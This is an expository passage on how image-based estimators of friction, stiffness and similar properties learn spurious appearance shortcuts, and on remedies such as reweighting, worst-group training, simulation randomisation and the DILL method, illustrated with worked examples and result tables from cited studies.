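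| Training data | Weight of colour | Weight of gloss | Accuracy, old site | Accuracy, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.94 | 1.39 | 95% | 50% |
| Colour independent of grip | 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| Colour independent, gloss uninformative everywhere | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows visual ambiguity. No informative cue remains, so the estimator can rely only on the base rate, which is 50% here because slippery and grippy surfaces are equally common. No change in training can improve on that, just as the extra infrared target in the wax task could not add temperature information to a colour image.

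Reducing colour's accuracy in the training data to just below 80% is enough to make the estimator follow gloss when the two disagree, but its confidence would still be wrong. If colour were right in 70% of the training cases, the estimator would put the chance that gloss is right at 63% when the cues disagree and 90% when they agree. At the new site, gloss is right 80% of the time whether or not the cues agree.

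### Adding the missing combinations

The most direct remedy is to count how many images show each combination of appearance and property, then collect more of the rare combinations, such as icy roads between green verges. This is slow because each new image needs a friction measurement.

Adding images from new sites helps more than adding images from existing ones. Sutter and colleagues tested this by discarding half of their roadside camera sites. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 77.5% at sites held out of training, but only from 86.8% to 86.7% when the same sites appeared in both training and validation. The loss at new sites therefore came mainly from having fewer sites, not fewer images. Poor-quality cameras gained most from the additional sites, improving by 6.4 percentage points compared with 1.8 for good ones.

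A developer can also generate the missing images. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026) adapted an image generator to 20 to 50 real photographs of a rare class. Adding its output to the training data improved detection of that class in chest X-rays and in photographs of cracked tiles, with diminishing returns as the share of synthetic images grew. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) reports that a network trained only on simulated images detected runways at night far better than one trained only on real images, which lacked night scenes. In daytime, simulated images could improve accuracy only when combined with real ones.

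A runway in a generated image can be labelled by sight, but friction can't, and a generated road has no friction coefficient (μ) to measure. Editing a real photograph avoids part of this problem. If a developer replaces only the snowy verge beside an icy road with a green one, the road's measured friction still applies. If the generator draws the ice as well, the label is a guess, and the ice will look the way ice usually looks in the generator's training images. The estimator could then learn the generator's style of ice as a new shortcut.

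### Randomising appearance in simulation

A simulator can pick a friction value at random for each scene, then pick the colours, textures, lighting and camera position independently of that value. Over thousands of scenes, none of these features predicts friction.

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 apply any of the methods in this section to friction, mass or stiffness, and the closest ones use video. Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, built separate datasets for the friction of a sliding object, the bounciness of a ball and the viscosity of a liquid. Each has 10,000 simulated training videos in which appearance, lighting and viewpoint vary as nuisance factors. One test set of 1,000 videos has the same range of appearances as the training data, and another has different lighting, viewpoints and colours. A further 100 videos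 are real. The real friction videos show five objects sliding on six surfaces, and the researchers measured the friction of each pair by dragging the object at constant speed with a spring scale.

Small read-out networks trained on two frozen video models, DynamiCrafter and V-JEPA 2, performed about equally well overall. Chat-style models that accept video did worse, although better prompts helped. A hand-built method did better than all of them. For friction, it tracks the object, fits a curve to its position and calculates μ from how quickly the object slows down. The motion therefore contained information that the trained models did not fully extract, even though appearance offered them no shortcut.

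*What a Drop Reveals* (2026) uses a system trained in simulation to estimate the stiffness of soft objects from videos of them being dropped. To test whether the system relies on appearance, the researchers rendered 200 simulated drops with their original textures, then rendered 182 of them again, once with each of five other objects' textures, for a total of 1,110 videos. The versions of each drop have identical motion and differ only in texture, so any change in the estimate must come from the texture.

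The same paper compares inputs on 830 drops re-simulated from real scenes. With colour video, the average error in the logarithm of stiffness was 0.753, and the score for ranking stiffness was 91.4%. With only the paths of tracked points, which carry no colour or texture, the error was 1.187 and the ranking score was 71.5%. The tracks may miss fine deformation that the video shows, so the gap does not prove that the system relied on texture.

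This kind of randomisation suits video because the motion still reveals the property. Applied in full to still images, it would remove the useful cues along with the spurious ones, because a still image contains no information about friction if the simulator sets gloss, frost and material independently of it. For a camera that judges the road ahead, the developer should randomise verges, sky and camera position but keep the links that have a physical cause. The simulator must then reproduce those links correctly, for instance by making a wet tile glossier by a realistic amount. Random textures that never occur on real ground do not help with this.

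### Reweighting rare combinations

When the data contain a few exceptions to the shortcut, a developer can give them more weight. Suppose the colour and gloss collection has 1,000 images, and colour predicts grip correctly in 950 of them and incorrectly in 50. Counting each exception 19 times gives the exceptions the same total weight as the other images (50 × 19 = 950), so colour no longer predicts grip in the weighted data.

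The weighted collection is less informative than its size suggests. A standard measure of its effective size is

(sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights = 1,900² ÷ 19,000 = 190

so the 1,000 weighted images provide about as much evidence as 190 equally weighted ones. A measurement error in one of the 50 exceptions also counts 19 times. If there are no exceptions at all, no choice of weights can help.

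Deep feature reweighting, a variant that takes less compute, refits only the last layer of the trained network on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples of every combination. Refitting cannot recover a cue such as gloss if the earlier layers have lost it.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group-robust training chooses the weights automatically. The developer sorts the training images into groups by appearance and label, here pale or dark and slippery or grippy. The objective is

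min over θ of max over g of E[loss(θ; x, y) | group g]

where θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its label and g for one of the groups. At each step, training calculates the loss in every group, raises the weight of those with a high loss, and updates the network accordingly.

In the example, a rule that follows colour is always right in two groups and always wrong in the other two. A rule that follows gloss is right 80% of the time in all four groups, so its worst-group loss is lower, no matter how rarely the colour rule fails.

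This objective can fail when a large network memorises the training examples that break the correlation. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) showed this on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and on faces where hair colour was correlated with gender. Only 56 of the 4,795 bird images showed waterbirds on land. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is close to zero in every group, so the objective has nothing left to correct. A strong penalty on large network weights prevented this. The table gives accuracy on test images.

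| Objective | Penalty on weights | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | Faces, average | Faces, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group loss | Standard | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Average loss | Strong | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group loss | Strong | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

Neither change alone was enough for the faces, but together they more than doubled worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

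Friction datasets may have far fewer exceptions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods on several tasks with 800 training images and only eight in each rare group. It also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates new exceptions. An image generator alters a training image enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed. If the class is the same, the network must have reacted to a misleading cue, and the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

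The table gives worst-group accuracy on three tasks where the misleading cue matched the label in 98% of the training images. The first task closely resembles the colour and gloss example.

| Task | Misleading cue | No correction | Last layer refitted | Worst-group loss | Generated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
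| Is a person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Does tissue contain a tumour? | Colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |

Generated exceptions gave the best results overall, but on a second version of the tissue task they lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The comparison also put refitting at a disadvantage, because refitting works better with images that the network has not already trained on, and none could be set aside here.

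Of the methods compared, only this one can work when a combination is missing entirely. In the experiments, however, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data. People can tell whether an altered face is still smiling, but they are poor at judging friction from photographs. For friction, the approach is therefore more plausible for changes to verges or sky, which don't affect the road's grip, than for changes to the road surface.

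Another obstacle is that reweighting and worst-group training both require labels showing which images are exceptions. An automatic tool for finding the exceptions labelled as few as 20% of the images in some rare groups correctly. The number of groups also doubles with each yes-or-no feature of a scene, so ten features and two friction classes make 2,048 groups, most of which would be empty in any realistic collection. With two validation images per rare group, as in Delzer and Bender's study, measured accuracy in a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it hard to tell which version of the network is better.

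Removing the shortcut is only part of the task. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) proves for a simple statistical model that worst-group error depends both on how much a classifier uses the spurious feature and on how well it uses the real one. In the example, eliminating colour leaves accuracy at 80%, and only a better measure of gloss or another cue can raise it.

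### Learning features that hold across sites

Invariance methods use differences between sites instead of labels for individual exceptions. They treat each site as a separate environment and penalise features whose relation to the label changes between sites. The best weight for colour is 2.94 at the old site and 0 at the new one, while the best weight for gloss is 1.39 at both, so an invariant estimator would keep gloss. This works only if colour's relation to slipperiness varies between the training sites. If pale ground is slippery at all of them, colour looks as stable as gloss. Delzer and Bender also note that independent comparisons of these methods have had mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes doing as well or better.

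Some methods filter the image instead. *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information* (Saito and Hotta, 2025) weakens the slowly varying parts of driving images, which reflect lighting and the camera's characteristics. It does not remove these parts completely because they also contain useful colour information. The networks, trained on video-game images, labelled the parts of real street scenes better than earlier methods did, but they were not used to estimate friction.

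*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar approach to robots that learn by trial and error. It broke up correlations by swapping one variable between two recorded situations that were otherwise similar, then used a learned model to predict what would happen next in the altered situation. It tested this method on eight simulated driving and manipulation tasks, with scores scaled so that ordinary training earned 1.00 under familiar conditions. In a driving task where traffic had been heavy by day and light by night, ordinary training scored 0.56 once that link was broken, compared with 0.99 for the new method. In a door-opening task, the scores were 0.08 and 0.61.

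Several methods designed for random noise did worse than ordinary training on some of the changed tasks, so general robustness does not remove the need to break the particular correlation. Ding and colleagues note that swaps can also break real causal links. Their inputs were short lists of numbers, such as positions and brightness, and swapping gloss between two photographs is much harder.

### DILL: separating the task from the view

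DILL, introduced by Kim, Kim and colleagues in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (September 2026), applies the idea to robots that act on camera images and instructions in everyday language. The method first trains two video encoders. The task encoder learns to give the same clip similar outputs under different viewpoints, backgrounds, lighting and image noise. The domain encoder learns to give different clips similar outputs if they share those conditions. A further training term discourages the two from encoding the same information.

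The robot's policy then learns to predict the task encoder's output for the next few frames, and to keep its summary of the current image free of what the domain encoder captures. It uses the prediction and the summary to choose its movements. The encoders are needed only in training, so the robot takes hardly any longer to act, but fine-tuning takes 42% more computation.

The main test deliberately creates a shortcut. In training, the policy saw five simulated tasks only from the left and five others only from the right. In testing, the views were swapped, so a policy that relied on the view would carry out the wrong task.

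| Training method | Success, familiar views | Success, swapped views | Did a task that belonged to the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Ordinary, with varied images added | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Predicting unseparated video features | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

Adding varied images barely helped, probably because each view in the final training data still appeared with only one group of tasks. Breaking the correlation between task and view removed most of the shortcut, even without prediction. Prediction mainly improved success on familiar views.

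In a broader simulated benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, DILL succeeded in 69.1% of trials with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds or image noise, compared with 57.7% for the best competing method. Its advantage came from camera changes and noise. The competitor did better with new backgrounds (93.6% against 70.0%) and new lighting (76.8% against 69.4%). It also did better when the benchmark included changes to instructions, layout and the robot's starting position (55.8% against 50.8%). DILL succeeded in only 2.9% of trials with reworded instructions.

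A test on a real robot arm paired red targets with the left view and blue targets with the right, then swapped the pairs. DILL followed the instruction in 80.2% of trials, compared with 29.7% for ordinary training. Trials in which the robot went for the colour first paired with the view fell from 47.2% to zero. In three other tasks, with moving backgrounds, shadows and clutter absent from the encoders' training data, success rose from 64.0% to 82.0%.

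None of these tests concerns friction or mass. They show that training can stop a robot from relying on camera position or background when the instruction identifies the right action. A friction estimator has no such input and must find the answer in the image. DILL's list of changes to ignore would also be wrong for a friction estimator, because it includes colour, lighting, blur and weather effects. An encoder trained on that list could learn to ignore the darkening of a wet road or the fine texture of gravel.

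### Cues that usually help

The DILL paper acknowledges a more general objection, that strong invariance can discard information that is useful in some situations. In the colour and gloss example, an estimator that ignores colour is 15 percentage points less accurate at the old site and 30 points more accurate at the new one. Its average accuracy is higher only if more than a third of its cases come from places like the new site. A robot that never leaves one warehouse might do better with the shortcut, as long as nobody changes the floor. The severity of errors also matters, because mistaking ice for a grippy surface usually does more harm than taking an unnecessary detour.

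Another input can sometimes supply the same information more reliably. A snowy verge is useful because it indicates cold weather, but a forecast also indicates this, regardless of how the roadside looks. Adding forecasts to the images raised the accuracy of Sutter and colleagues' classifier by 6.0 percentage points at familiar camera sites and by 11.6 points (from 69.1% to 80.7%) at new ones.

The gain at new sites depended partly on which sites each model trained on. A second model combined the image network's output with the forecast. It trained on sites that were not in the image network's training data, so it could learn how much weight to give the network's output at an unfamiliar site. When both models trained on the same sites, accuracy at new ones was 78.5%, and the forecast's share of the second model's decisions fell from 34% to 21%. The forecasts come on a 3 km grid, so they can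 indicate freezing conditions but cannot distinguish an icy bridge from the wet road on either side of it.
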